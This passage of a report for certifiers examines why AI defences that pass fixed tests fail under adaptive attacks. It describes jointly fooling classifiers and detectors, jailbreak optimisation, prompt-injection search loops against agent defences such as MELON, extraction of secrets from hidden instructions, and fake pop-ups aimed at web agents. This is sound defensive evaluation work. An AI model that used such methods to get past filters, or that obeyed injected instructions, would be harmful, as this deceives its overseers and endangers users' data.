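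Attackers can also work without the model's gradients, either by changing the input and watching the output, or by attacking a similar model and reusing the inputs that fooled it. A later section explains how comparing these attacks with gradient attacks can reveal gradient masking in a developer's report.

### Detectors

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, a second model that rejects suspicious inputs. The mail company's filter is one such detector. An attacker has to find a single input that both fools the classifier and passes the detector.

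Suppose the mail company tests the agent and the filter separately. Without the filter, 8% of its hostile messages make the agent leak, and the filter misses 5% of hostile messages. The company multiplies these figures and reports an attack success rate of 0.4%. But multiplying is valid only if the two kinds of failure are unrelated, and an attacker will look for messages that cause both. Attacking the filter alone isn't a fair test either, since it may only find messages that pass the filter but don't make the agent leak.

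Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, show how to attack both at once. Take a classifier with $N$ labels and raw scores $Z_F(x)$, and a detector whose score $Z_D(x)$ is positive when it flags an input. They combine them into one classifier $G$ with an extra label, "caught":

$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases}Z_F(x)_i & i\le N\\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j & i=N+1.\end{cases}$$

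If the classifier's top score is 8 and the detector's score is 0.5, "caught" gets $1.5\times 8=12$ and wins. If the detector's score is $-0.5$, "caught" gets 4 and the classifier's label wins. The attacker can run an ordinary gradient attack on $G$ and aim for any wrong label other than "caught". In their test on handwritten digits, one detector caught 98% of attacks made against the classifier alone. The attack on $G$ evaded it every time, with changes only about 10% larger.

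Carlini and Wagner kept $G$ mostly linear because a search works badly when the loss varies by several orders of magnitude, and they warn that the most obvious choice of loss often makes a defence look much stronger than it is. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that the loss in some developers' tests was such a poor measure of success that an attack could have failed even if the search had found the loss's highest value.

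A developer might respond by training the detector on the attacks that beat it. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) reports trying this repeatedly with an image detector. After each round of retraining, a new adaptive attack found images that fooled both the detector and the classifier.

### Attacks that can pass for adaptive

The failed attack on the rounding classifier was a fixed attack, even though it had white-box access, ran automatically and took 1,000 steps. Developers sometimes cite each of these features in test reports as evidence that an attack was adaptive.

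Testers may not use the white-box access they have, and an adaptive attack may not require it. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the adaptive attackers never see the model's weights. They plant text in the data an agent reads, watch what the agent does, and revise the text.

Carlini and colleagues warn against running even the best existing attacks with their default settings, because the attacks' designers tuned those settings to earlier defences. An adaptive attack does not need to be elaborate. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences, and their successful attacks were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks the developers had tried. Developers often made the mistake of reusing an "adaptive" attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

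AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's test, is a harder case because it adjusts itself as it runs. It consists of four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. Two are versions of projected gradient descent with different losses. Their step size starts at twice the allowed change. At set checkpoints, the program halves the step size and continues from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stalled. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, makes up to 5,000 random tries without using gradients.

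AutoAttack is still a fixed attack. It adjusts its step size according to progress, but it uses the same rule for every defence, and halving the step size doesn't help when the gradient is zero. On the rounding classifier, both gradient-descent attacks would be stuck, though the random tries would probably find the corner. Combining different attacks is useful for this reason. On 49 models without randomness, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported in all but one case. Croce and Hein offer it as a minimal test and don't claim it is the ultimate attack. For defences that use randomness, they changed it to average 20 gradients at each step and dropped the smallest-change attack. These changes are a step towards an adaptive attack, but they suit random defences in general and don't account for how a particular one works.

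An attacker can run a general-purpose optimiser unchanged against a new defence. GCG, a well-known jailbreak program, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in all, to write a 20-token ending for a forbidden request (tokens are words or parts of words). The result is tuned to the system under attack, but the attacker has used no knowledge of the defence, and Nasr et al. don't count this as adaptive. He et al. call an attacker adaptive for observing the deployed system and revising the attack, although they also assume that the attacker knows every technical detail except secret credentials. A certifier who reads "adaptive" in a test report should therefore ask which meaning the developer intended.

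Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence against prompt injection, with and without explicit knowledge of its design. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the retrieved material. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON flags the material as containing planted instructions. A search given no explicit information about this design succeeded 76% of the time. When given full details, the search quickly found texts that had different effects in the two runs, and success rose to 95%.

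An attacker may also know everything about a defence but make little effort to break it. Someone who has read a filter's source code but sends only three messages has made an adaptive attack, but its failure is only weak evidence that the filter is robust. Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. They argue that if attacks take one second on one defence and ten seconds on another, the second defence is no more robust. The developers of the random-resizing defence had dismissed a more thorough attack as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried it out by averaging over the randomness and broke the defence completely.

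Some limits on the attacker are fair. If the mail company really blocks senders after 100 messages, its threat model can include that limit, but it can't limit how long an attacker practises beforehand on a copy of the agent. Nasr and colleagues distinguish a defence that would take more computation to break than current technology can supply from one that an attacker could break with a few days on rented processors.

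Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all of the thirteen defences they studied. As a general rule, that now looks too strong. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) reported an AI agent that broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) described agents that invent new attack algorithms. Against one safety model, these algorithms succeeded on up to 80% of dangerous requests, compared with at most 50% for existing algorithms. The paper proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum standard for testing defences. It also reports some success with algorithms that were discovered on unrelated models and then run against a defence they weren't designed for. By the definition used here, those were fixed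 attacks.

*AutoRISE* (2026) argues that defenders should expect attackers to change their method as well as their prompts. Its agent rewrites the attack program, and the attacks improved as the agent was given more freedom to rewrite it. These later results still don't establish how often an agent could break an unfamiliar defence without an expert's help.

### The attack loop for language models

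Text, unlike pixel values, can't be changed in tiny steps, and replacing one word can completely change a model's answer. Nasr and colleagues describe a more general loop that covers most adaptive attacks on language models. The attacker proposes candidate attacks, scores them, selects the promising ones, and updates the method for proposing the next batch.

A tester attacking the mail agent might start with fifty messages. Each message gets a score based on how close the agent came to leaking correspondence and how suspicious the filter rated the message. The tester keeps the best ten, works out what they have in common, and writes fifty more. Because the score includes the filter's rating, the tester is attacking the agent and the filter jointly. Nasr and colleagues did this with several commercial and research detectors, feeding each detector's confidence back into the search.

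The loop takes four main forms:

| Form | How it proposes and updates |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Estimates useful directions in the model's numerical representation of text, then converts the result back into valid tokens |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model writes candidates, and training adjusts its weights to make successful kinds of attack more likely |
| Search | A program keeps a population of candidates, and a language model writes variations on the best ones |
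| People | Human attackers study the responses and try something else |

Gradient methods are reliable on images but are the weakest of the four for text. Nasr and colleagues call them unreliable and generally recommend the other three. Human attackers are still very effective. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the more than 500 entrants in a contest collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the entrants, since a scenario counted against the defence if any one of them broke it, but it suggests that a certifier shouldn't rely on software alone.

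More recent systems train the attacker more thoroughly. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model trained to query a chosen defender repeatedly and refine its attacks. This attacker found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series and succeeded in far more prompt-injection scenarios than GPT-5.5 did with similar access to the defender.

The score is a weak point in all the automated attacks. Developers often use another model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and an optimiser can learn to produce attacks that the judge marks as successful even though they failed against the target. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

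An attack is adaptive in this report's sense only if the tester runs the loop and builds knowledge of the defence into it, either by choosing a score that includes the filter or by telling the model that writes the candidates how the defence works. The MELON results show that running the loop alone isn't enough.

### Should the attacker know the defence?

An adaptive attack assumes a well-informed attacker. The justification comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning and say that a threat model should give the attacker complete knowledge of the defence's inner workings.

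The argument is mainly about what happens after a leak. A company can replace a leaked password in minutes. If its filter works only while nobody knows what it looks for, a former employee can make it useless by revealing this, and the company then needs a new filter. Carlini and colleagues therefore accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each input qualify, as long as the attacker knows how the system draws them. If the system instead adds one fixed random number to every output, the attacker can work it out by comparing the outputs with what they should have been, so that number doesn't qualify.

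One objection is that real attackers often know less. Strangers who write to the mail agent haven't read its source code, and most will send a trick they found online. A filter that stops nearly all of these tricks is worth having, even if its designer could get past it. Nasr and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their MELON results also suggest that attackers succeed less often when they know less about the defense, in that case by 19 percentage points.

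The same results show why a certifier shouldn't rely on it, because an attacker without that knowledge still succeeded three times in four. Carlini and Wagner consider an attacker who knows only the type of detector and how the developer trained it. That attacker can train a substitute on different data, attack the substitute with full access, and try the results on the real system. Attackers also learn over time, and an attestation may have to hold for months, during which more people will study the product than ever did on the developer's staff.

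Carlini and colleagues say there is "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. That seems right for a claim of robustness but too strict for a first screening. Carlini and Wagner used uninformed attacks as an easy initial test, and six of the ten detectors they tested did significantly worse than their developers had believed. A defence that fails against an uninformed attacker will also fail against an informed one, so the certifier doesn't need to test it further.

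The objection still allows a narrower claim. The earlier example claim for the mail agent assumed an attacker who doesn't know the agent's hidden instructions. A certifier could accept that assumption if the company can replace the instructions without weakening the defence, and if the certifier has tried to make the agent reveal them and failed. If the agent reveals them after a few simple questions, the certifier should assume that the attacker has them too.

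## Defences that withstood fixed attacks and failed against adaptive ones

Since 2016, researchers have repeatedly attacked published defences that had done well in their developers' own tests. Most of those defences were much weaker than claimed. A certifier can use this record to estimate how likely a new test result is to hold up when people who want the defence to fail attack it again.

### Image classifiers up to 2018

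An early case is defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016 as a way of training a classifier. It also pushed the classifier's raw scores very far apart, which can mask the gradient, as explained above. Carlini and Wagner broke the defence the same year, and Tramèr and colleagues describe how to break it simply by dividing the scores by a large constant. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed the ten detectors mentioned earlier.

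Athalye and colleagues then checked defences more systematically. From the papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, they took every defence whose developers claimed, without a proof, that it withstood an attacker with white-box access. There were nine, including one proposed only for detecting adversarial examples. Seven of them masked gradients. The team broke six of those seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the developers' limits on pixel changes.

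| Defence | What it did | Accuracy under the developers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turned each pixel value into a row of switches | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Also trained the classifier on attacked images | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Cropped, compressed or rebuilt the image first | Over 60% | 0% |
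| Random resizing | Resized and padded each image by random amounts | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Swapped the image for a nearby one that a generative model rated more probable | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trained on attacks made against an earlier model | 16% | 15% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of bits, which change from 0 to 1 one after another as the value rises. With ten bits, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The developers believed that classifiers are easy to fool because they respond almost linearly to small changes, and they designed the encoding to break that linearity. They knew that standard attacks wouldn't work on it and tried to allow for that.

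A switch is either on or off, so a small change to the pixel usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. The developers therefore wrote a special attack that worked on the switches. It left the classifier with 50% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 8 of the usual 256 brightness levels. They then trained the classifier on images altered by this attack, and its accuracy under the attack rose to 80%.

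Athalye and colleagues ran the real switches on the forward pass but treated each one as a gradual ramp on the backward pass. This showed which way to push each pixel. Accuracy without the extra training fell to 0%, and was only 1% when they halved the allowed change.

When Athalye and colleagues ran the developers' attack on the trained version, they got the same 80% accuracy, so the original report was correct. Their own attack cut accuracy to 30%. A classifier trained against strong attacks and without any switches kept 47% within the same limit, so the switches had made it worse. The developers had trained the classifier to resist a weak attack, and it failed against a stronger one. There was a sign of this in the developers' own tests, where images designed to fool a different model had already cut accuracy to 67%, and an attacker with full access should do at least as well.

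The table omits four of the nine defences. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, fell to 0% accuracy. Its developers had tested it only with a single-step attack. Defense-GAN, the generator-based defence described above, was the partial break, falling to 55%. The detection method, which measured how an image sits among its nearest neighbours, fell to 5% under an attack that used no knowledge of how the detector worked. It missed altered images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, so a better fixed attack would have exposed the weakness. The fourth, adversarial training in its original form, held up and is described later in this section.

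### Thirteen defences whose developers mostly did try adaptive attacks

Developers responded to these results by testing more of their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Nearly all of the thirteen had withstood some adaptive attack by their own developers, so a developer's report of adaptive testing is also weak evidence of robustness.

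| Defence | What it did | Developers' figure | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Kept only the largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% |
| "The Odds are Odd" | Flagged images whose scores changed unusually when it added noise | 71.4% of attacks caught | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combined many classifiers, each trained on a different yes-or-no task | 57% accuracy | Under 5% |
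| Ensemble diversity | Combined classifiers trained to differ from one another | 48.4% accuracy | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Blended each image with others and averaged the answers | About 57% accuracy | 43.9% |

The ensemble failed against a simple attack. Its developers had trained several networks to disagree about the wrong labels, hoping that an image that fooled one would not fool the rest. They tested it with many attacks, but three of the main ones were closely related to projected gradient descent, so if one failed, the others probably would too. They also ran each of these three for only ten steps, each a tenth of the allowed change. Starting from the original image, such an attack can move a pixel to the edge of the allowed range only if all ten steps push it in the same direction.

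Tramèr and colleagues began with the developers' own code. Tripling the step size cut the ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 26%. With 50 steps accuracy fell to 20%, and with 250 steps to 10%, after which extra steps made no difference. Making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. On the remaining images, they used a different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image that the ensemble gets wrong and moves back towards the original while the answer stays wrong. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times reduced accuracy to 0%.

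None of these changes depended on how the ensemble worked. Tramèr and colleagues tuned the attack to this defence, but a careful tester who knew nothing about its design might have found the same settings. Some of the results that people cite as evidence for adaptive attacks occurred because developers stopped testing too early.

Some defences add little robustness. One defence for handwritten digits compressed each image before classifying it, and its developers claimed over 75% accuracy when an attacker could change 55 pixels. A new attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, and earlier researchers had reported 15 for a classifier with no defence. The claim should have looked suspicious from the start, since other work had shown that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a different digit. A detector for speech recognition helped slightly, raising the distortion an attacker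 needed from 41 to 46 units out of a range of 65,536.

Another defence combined three networks with a lot of random sampling. It misread unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, more or less at random, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier got it wrong.

Mixup inference kept the most accuracy of the defences in the table, but mostly because its underlying classifier had already been through a form of adversarial training. That classifier scored 42.5% without blending, so blending added at most 1.4 percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues note that they could probably have lowered the defence's accuracy further with more computing time.

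The paper reporting the thirteen results sets out to show that the original tests were inadequate, and it says that some version of these techniques may still improve robustness. Its results are unusually well confirmed. When contacted before publication, all but one of the teams that developed the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team didn't reply.

### The twelve language model defences

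In 2025, Nasr and colleagues repeated the exercise on twelve language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Developers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of them.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
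| RPO | Adds an instruction optimised to block known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Does the same for agents | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Three separate detectors that screen text | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | A detector of the same general kind | 71% |
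| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

The team used different tests for different defences, so the table can't rank them. PIGuard's 71% doesn't establish that it is safer than MetaSecAlign.

AgentDojo tests agents on simulated office and banking tasks with instructions planted in the data. Its fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against agents protected by Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and a reported 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The mail company from the earlier example could have installed any of these three defences, run the standard test and published an honest figure well within its customers' expectations. An attacker using a search program to rewrite the planted text would still have succeeded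 nearly every time.

Adaptive attacks beat all three defences that rely on instructions to the model. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that beat a model with the extra instructions and the kinds that beat it without them. One of the three, Prompt Sandwiching, reminds the agent of the user's request. A successful attack presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could fulfil that request, so the reminder helped the attacker.

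The three trained defences failed in the same way as thermometer encoding. Their developers had assembled attacks, partly by hand and partly with optimisation, and trained the models to resist them. The new attacker learned to imitate the system's own instructions, and the training examples evidently hadn't prepared the models for that.

In the contest mentioned above, more than 500 people produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. These counts aren't success rates, because they come without the number of attempts. The fixed attack used for comparison succeeded in none of the scenarios.

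Zhan and colleagues, a separate group, reached a similar result in the same year. They bypassed all eight of the prompt injection defences they tested, with success rates above 50%, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026).

### How large is the gap?

Results from 2026 are more mixed than a success rate near zero for fixed attacks and near 100% for adaptive ones.

He and colleagues retested seven of Nasr and colleagues' twelve defences on two small open models, comparing the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On the first model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On the second, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Some of the rise could come from the choice of cases rather than from adapting, because the team ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run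 the adaptive ones on only 40, which it selected as a "vulnerable subset".

The strength of the attacker matters at least as much. At most 50% of adaptive attacks succeeded against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign in the newer tests, compared with 71% to 96% in Nasr and colleagues' tests. The models and cases differ, so the results don't contradict each other. But a certifier who had seen only the newer figures could have thought these defences fail half as often as they can.

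Even fixed attacks can do serious damage to agents that browse the web. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built pop-ups that look like ordinary notices, such as a request to sign in again, with a button that leads to the attacker's page or downloads a harmful file. They counted an attack as a success only if the agent completed the harmful action, for instance by typing into the fake sign-in form, before any alarm was raised. The adaptive attacker received a description of the defence and could revise each pop-up for up to ten rounds.

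Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both for agents that see only screenshots and for agents that also read a list of the page's buttons and fields. But the fixed pop-ups had already succeeded about 78% and 81% of the time, respectively, on average across the same defences. Most of these defences gave little protection even against the fixed pop-ups, and three detectors never raised an alarm on them.

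SnapGuard is a detector that inspects screenshots. Fixed pop-ups got past it in 15.9% of runs with one kind of agent and 24.3% with the other, while adaptive pop-ups got past it in 80.6% and 78.3%. Nearly all of its alarms on the fixed pages came from a check that flags screenshots with low visual complexity. Most pages fell below the threshold because the screenshots had plain borders, so SnapGuard caught most of the fixed attacks for a reason that had little to do with the attacks themselves. The adaptive attacker could change the background, and with it the complexity score.

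Several of the defences had also cut attack success to nearly 0% on an older set of pop-ups, which stated the attacker's demand openly. A developer could therefore have reported a near-perfect result or a very poor one, depending on whether it tested with the older or the newer set, without adapting the attack to the defence in either case. A certifier should ask which fixed attacks the developer used before drawing conclusions from the reported figure.

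Munirathinam attacked a product he had developed himself. One of his detectors looks for stretches of text that resemble known attacks, allowing for synonyms, much as biologists match stretches of DNA. It caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none of the new ones he wrote with knowledge of its synonym table. A second detector, which looks for changes in writing style, caught every attack at first, but none when the attacks were too short for it to judge.

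He then ran the short attacks, which he had designed against the writing-style detector alone, on all his detectors together. The combination caught 20 out of 20. He takes this as partial support for using many different detectors, but the sample is small, and for the combination these were fixed attacks. Someone would have to design attacks against the whole combination to find out whether it is any better.

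### Adversarial training

The best-supported exception in this record is adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues published in 2018. Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce its loss on the training images. Adversarial training adjusts them to reduce the loss on the worst allowed version of each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in B}L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

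Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $B$ for the allowed changes and $L_\theta$ for the loss with those weights. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. Throughout training, they repeatedly attack the current classifier and train it on the resulting adversarial examples.

Adversarial training that runs the attack inside the training loop differs from thermometer encoding and StruQ because it optimises each new attack against the current classifier. Attacks collected in advance go out of date as soon as the model learns to resist them. Running the attack in the loop is a kind of adaptive attack repeated many thousands of times, so a shortcut that only hides the gradient is less likely to survive it.

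Athalye and colleagues attacked this defence along with the other eight and could not reduce its robustness below what its developers had claimed. On small colour photographs it kept 47% accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 0.031. Cascade adversarial training, a related method that needs less computation, also came out almost exactly as robust as its developers had claimed, but its accuracy was only 16%, for changes half as large. Its developers had used a strong attack in their own tests and published the low figure.

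Developers claimed only modest protection for the defences that survived. Few buyers would call a classifier secure if it gets only 47% of attacked photographs right. Engstrom and colleagues' rotation tests also showed that the protection mainly covers the changes used in training. By the time of Athalye and colleagues' study, researchers had also found the training method hard to apply to large photographs in many categories.

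Adversarial training also depends on a good attack during training. When k-Winners-Take-All was combined with adversarial training, its developers reported 50.0% accuracy, but a better attack reduced this to 0.16%. The defence had masked gradients so thoroughly that the attack used in training could hardly find any adversarial examples. A report that says only that a model was "adversarially trained" therefore doesn't give the certifier enough information.

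He and colleagues applied a version of the idea to agents. They first train an attacker, rewarding it for successful attacks and giving it an extra reward for strategies its earlier attacks didn't cover. They then train the agent on the resulting attacks, rewarding it for checking whether each action follows from the user's request. Six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time, averaging 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other.

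The result is promising, but the team tested its own defence, as the developers of nearly all the broken defences did. In the same study, the team's attacks did less damage to PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign than Nasr and colleagues' attacks had, so the low figures for its own defence may partly reflect weaker attacks. A certifier would learn more from independent attackers using Nasr and colleagues' methods than from a seventh attack by the developers.

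### A filter outside the model

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) report the other apparent success in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They placed three secrets, such as an access token, in a chatbot's hidden instructions. A second language model tried to extract them. It wrote ten messages per round and used the replies to improve on its best attempts. The team compared nine configurations, from no defence to all the defences together.

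After 25 rounds, most of the defences still seemed effective. The defence that repeated the security rules at the start and end of the hidden instructions had a leak rate of 0.4%, and its worst leak was a fragment. The team then let the attacker continue for up to 500 rounds. All five defences below had a severe leak, defined as a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, where each secret counts for 0.3.

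| Defence | Round of the first severe leak |
|---|---|
| Screening incoming messages | 39 |
| Rules against revealing credentials | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Ranking the hidden instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Repeating the rules at both ends | 277 |

The defences leaked almost nothing to the attacker for dozens or hundreds of rounds, then leaked nearly everything in a single round. A tester who stopped at round 250 would have had no warning that the last defence was about to fail.

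An output filter, by contrast, never leaked. This is ordinary program code that compares each reply with the hidden instructions and blocks it if they share a stretch of text. No message can talk it into making an exception. The team ran the filter alone three times, and three more times together with the other defences, for 500 rounds each, and reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (Six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000, so one of the figures in the paper must be wrong.)

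The finding of zero leaks is much narrower than it appears. Like the filter, the program that scored the attacks looks for exact text: the secrets, the bot's name, or seven consecutive words from the hidden instructions. The filter has therefore already blocked almost anything the scorer would count as a leak. If the chatbot had revealed a secret in code or spelled it out letter by letter, the filter would have let it through and the scorer would have recorded a success for the defence. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The result is useful confirmation that the filter blocks what it was written to block, but testing whether the secrets were safe would require a different scorer.

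The attacker also had no reason to look for ways to disguise a leak, because a disguised leak earned it no points. An attacker who knew how the filter worked would probably try disguising the leak first.

Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself broke, but their results include a partial exception. When they combined all the defences except the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst score was 0.1. A single secret is worth 0.3, so no secret leaked in a form the scorer could recognise. The combination did far better than any of its parts, and the team credits it with limiting the damage. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools, so an independent replication would help here too.

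Such a filter would be of little use to the mail company. It works for a chatbot because the chatbot never needs to repeat its access token. The mail agent has to write about its customer's correspondence, so blocking every reply that contains text from the mailbox would block much of its legitimate work.

Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off with web agents. When they retrained one detector on their own attack pages, attack success fell from 87.0% and 91.5% to zero, but the detector raised false alarms on 76.7% and 38.9% of harmless pop-ups. DeAction checks each action against the user's task. With one kind of agent, the adaptive attack raised attack success against it only slightly, from 70.4% to 74.1%, but DeAction also raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. A certifier who looks only at attack success could approve a product that blocks nearly everything.

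### What the record says about a new defence

Suppose the mail company installs a new filter, tries 1,000 known attacks on it, and reports that none succeeded. Nobody has yet attacked the filter with knowledge of how it works. The record suggests the following argument:

1. Most defences that did well in their developers' tests failed to live up to their claims when stronger attackers tried them.
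2. The new filter has done well in its developer's tests, and nothing important sets it apart from those earlier defences.
3. So its claim will probably fail too.

A simple count across five papers gives 50 defences bypassed out of 52, or 96%. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors out of ten, Athalye and colleagues seven defences out of nine, Tramèr and colleagues thirteen out of thirteen, Nasr and colleagues twelve out of twelve, and Zhan and colleagues eight out of eight. The count excludes the seven from He and colleagues because all of them were already among Nasr and colleagues' twelve.

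One objection to the 96% figure is that researchers choose weak targets. Breaking a defence makes a good paper, while a failed attack usually goes unpublished, so researchers who want a publication will pick defences that seem likely to fail and may not report the ones they can't break. If so, the 96% figure reflects their choice of targets more than the quality of defences.

The objection has some force against most of these sets. Nasr and colleagues chose their twelve defences to cover a range of techniques, which is sensible but left them free to pick. Tramèr and colleagues' selection is more reassuring. They considered only defences that independent reviewers had accepted at a leading conference, took one example of each idea, and published results for every defence they initially selected. They chose one partly because it improved on an earlier defence and so seemed likely to be strong.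 Still, they read the papers before choosing, and researchers with their experience can probably spot a weak defence.

The objection mostly does not apply to Athalye and colleagues' set, because they took every defence of a stated kind from one conference. Seven of the nine defences (78%) failed, which is lower than 96% but still high. The two that withstood the attacks were both forms of adversarial training. With only nine defences, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from about 40% to 97%, even if they were a random sample of their kind.

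The cases are also less independent than their number suggests. Nicholas Carlini was among the attackers in four of the five sets. Many of the image defences failed because of gradient masking, so seven failures at one conference may be closer to one repeated mistake than to seven independent ones. A new defence that avoids gradient masking could have better prospects. But the language model defences had no such common flaw and still failed, mostly against attackers who couldn't see the model's weights.

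These cases may not apply to the product a certifier is assessing. Nearly all of them are research prototypes. The exceptions include Model Armor, Google's proprietary detector, which failed as badly as the rest, but one commercial product is a small sample. A company can also watch for attacks, suspend accounts and update its filter, and the attackers in these studies faced none of those measures. The cases also provide little evidence about defences that work in a different way. Athalye and colleagues left out two that came with proofs. He and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, so that the text can't redirect the plan.

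"Failed" also covers a range of outcomes. Defense-GAN, for example, still classified 55% of the images correctly. The record concerns whether developers' claims held up, so a developer who claims less is more likely to be right, as the 16% claimed for cascade adversarial training illustrates.

A certifier could reasonably start by assuming that an ordinary defence with a near-zero reported attack success rate has perhaps a one in five chance of keeping that rate against a capable adaptive attacker. This estimate is a judgement based mainly on the seven out of nine. The other sets lower it very little because of how their targets were chosen. There is also a good case for one in ten, but it is hard to see a case for any figure above one half.

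The failure of all 1,000 of the mail company's attacks should not lead the certifier to raise this estimate. The defences in the record had also passed their developers' tests, so the starting figure already accounts for that. A statement that the company tried an adaptive attack should not raise the estimate by much either, given what happened to the thirteen defences. A failed attempt by capable outsiders would count for considerably more, since surviving such attempts separates Madry and colleagues' defence from most of the others.

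The low starting figure justifies refusing to sign off on the filter based only on the company's own tests, and asking for an adaptive attack by someone else. But the record can't establish that this particular filter is weak. If the certifier reported that the filter fails because most filters fail, the company could rightly object that nobody had broken it.

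## Checking whether the developer's attacks were sound

Two developers send the certifier identical reports, each on a small classifier that takes two numbers. Both accurately report that they started at the input $(1,1)$, allowed the attacker to move each number by up to 0.35, and ran projected gradient descent for 1,000 steps, and that the attack failed.

One classifier computes the score $3a-2b+2$ and answers "yes" when it is positive. The score at $(1,1)$ is 3, and the worst allowed change lowers it only to 1.25, so the classifier is robust within the limit. The other is the rounding classifier from the earlier example, which is easy to defeat but hides its gradient, so the attack never moved from its starting point.

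Rereading the reports won't help the certifier, but a few more runs will.

| Run | Robust classifier | Rounding classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The reported attack | Fails | Fails |
| The same attack with 2,000 steps | Fails | Fails |
| The same attack with no limit on the changes | Succeeds within four steps | Fails |
| 10,000 random changes within the limit | None succeeds | About 100 succeed |

The certifier can use the last two runs to distinguish the classifiers without knowing about the rounding or taking on the separate job of inventing an attack.

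### Consistency checks

Carlini and colleagues recommend a series of such checks. Most compare two results that must come out in a certain order if the attacks work. If the order is wrong, at least one attack is faulty, even if nobody yet knows why.

An attack on an image classifier should succeed on every image if there is no limit on the changes it can make. The attacker could turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, and a classifier that still answered "cat" would be wrong. Finite limits can also expose a faulty attack. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker who can change each one by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same plain grey. The classifier has to give that grey image a single label, which is right for at most 10% of a test set with ten equally common categories. If the developer reports 30% accuracy at that limit, its attack is missing adversarial examples.

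An attack can pass this check and still be too weak. A defence might flatten the loss only near each original image. Once the limit is removed, an attack that takes long steps can leave the flat area and succeed, even though it would fail within the limit stated in the claim.

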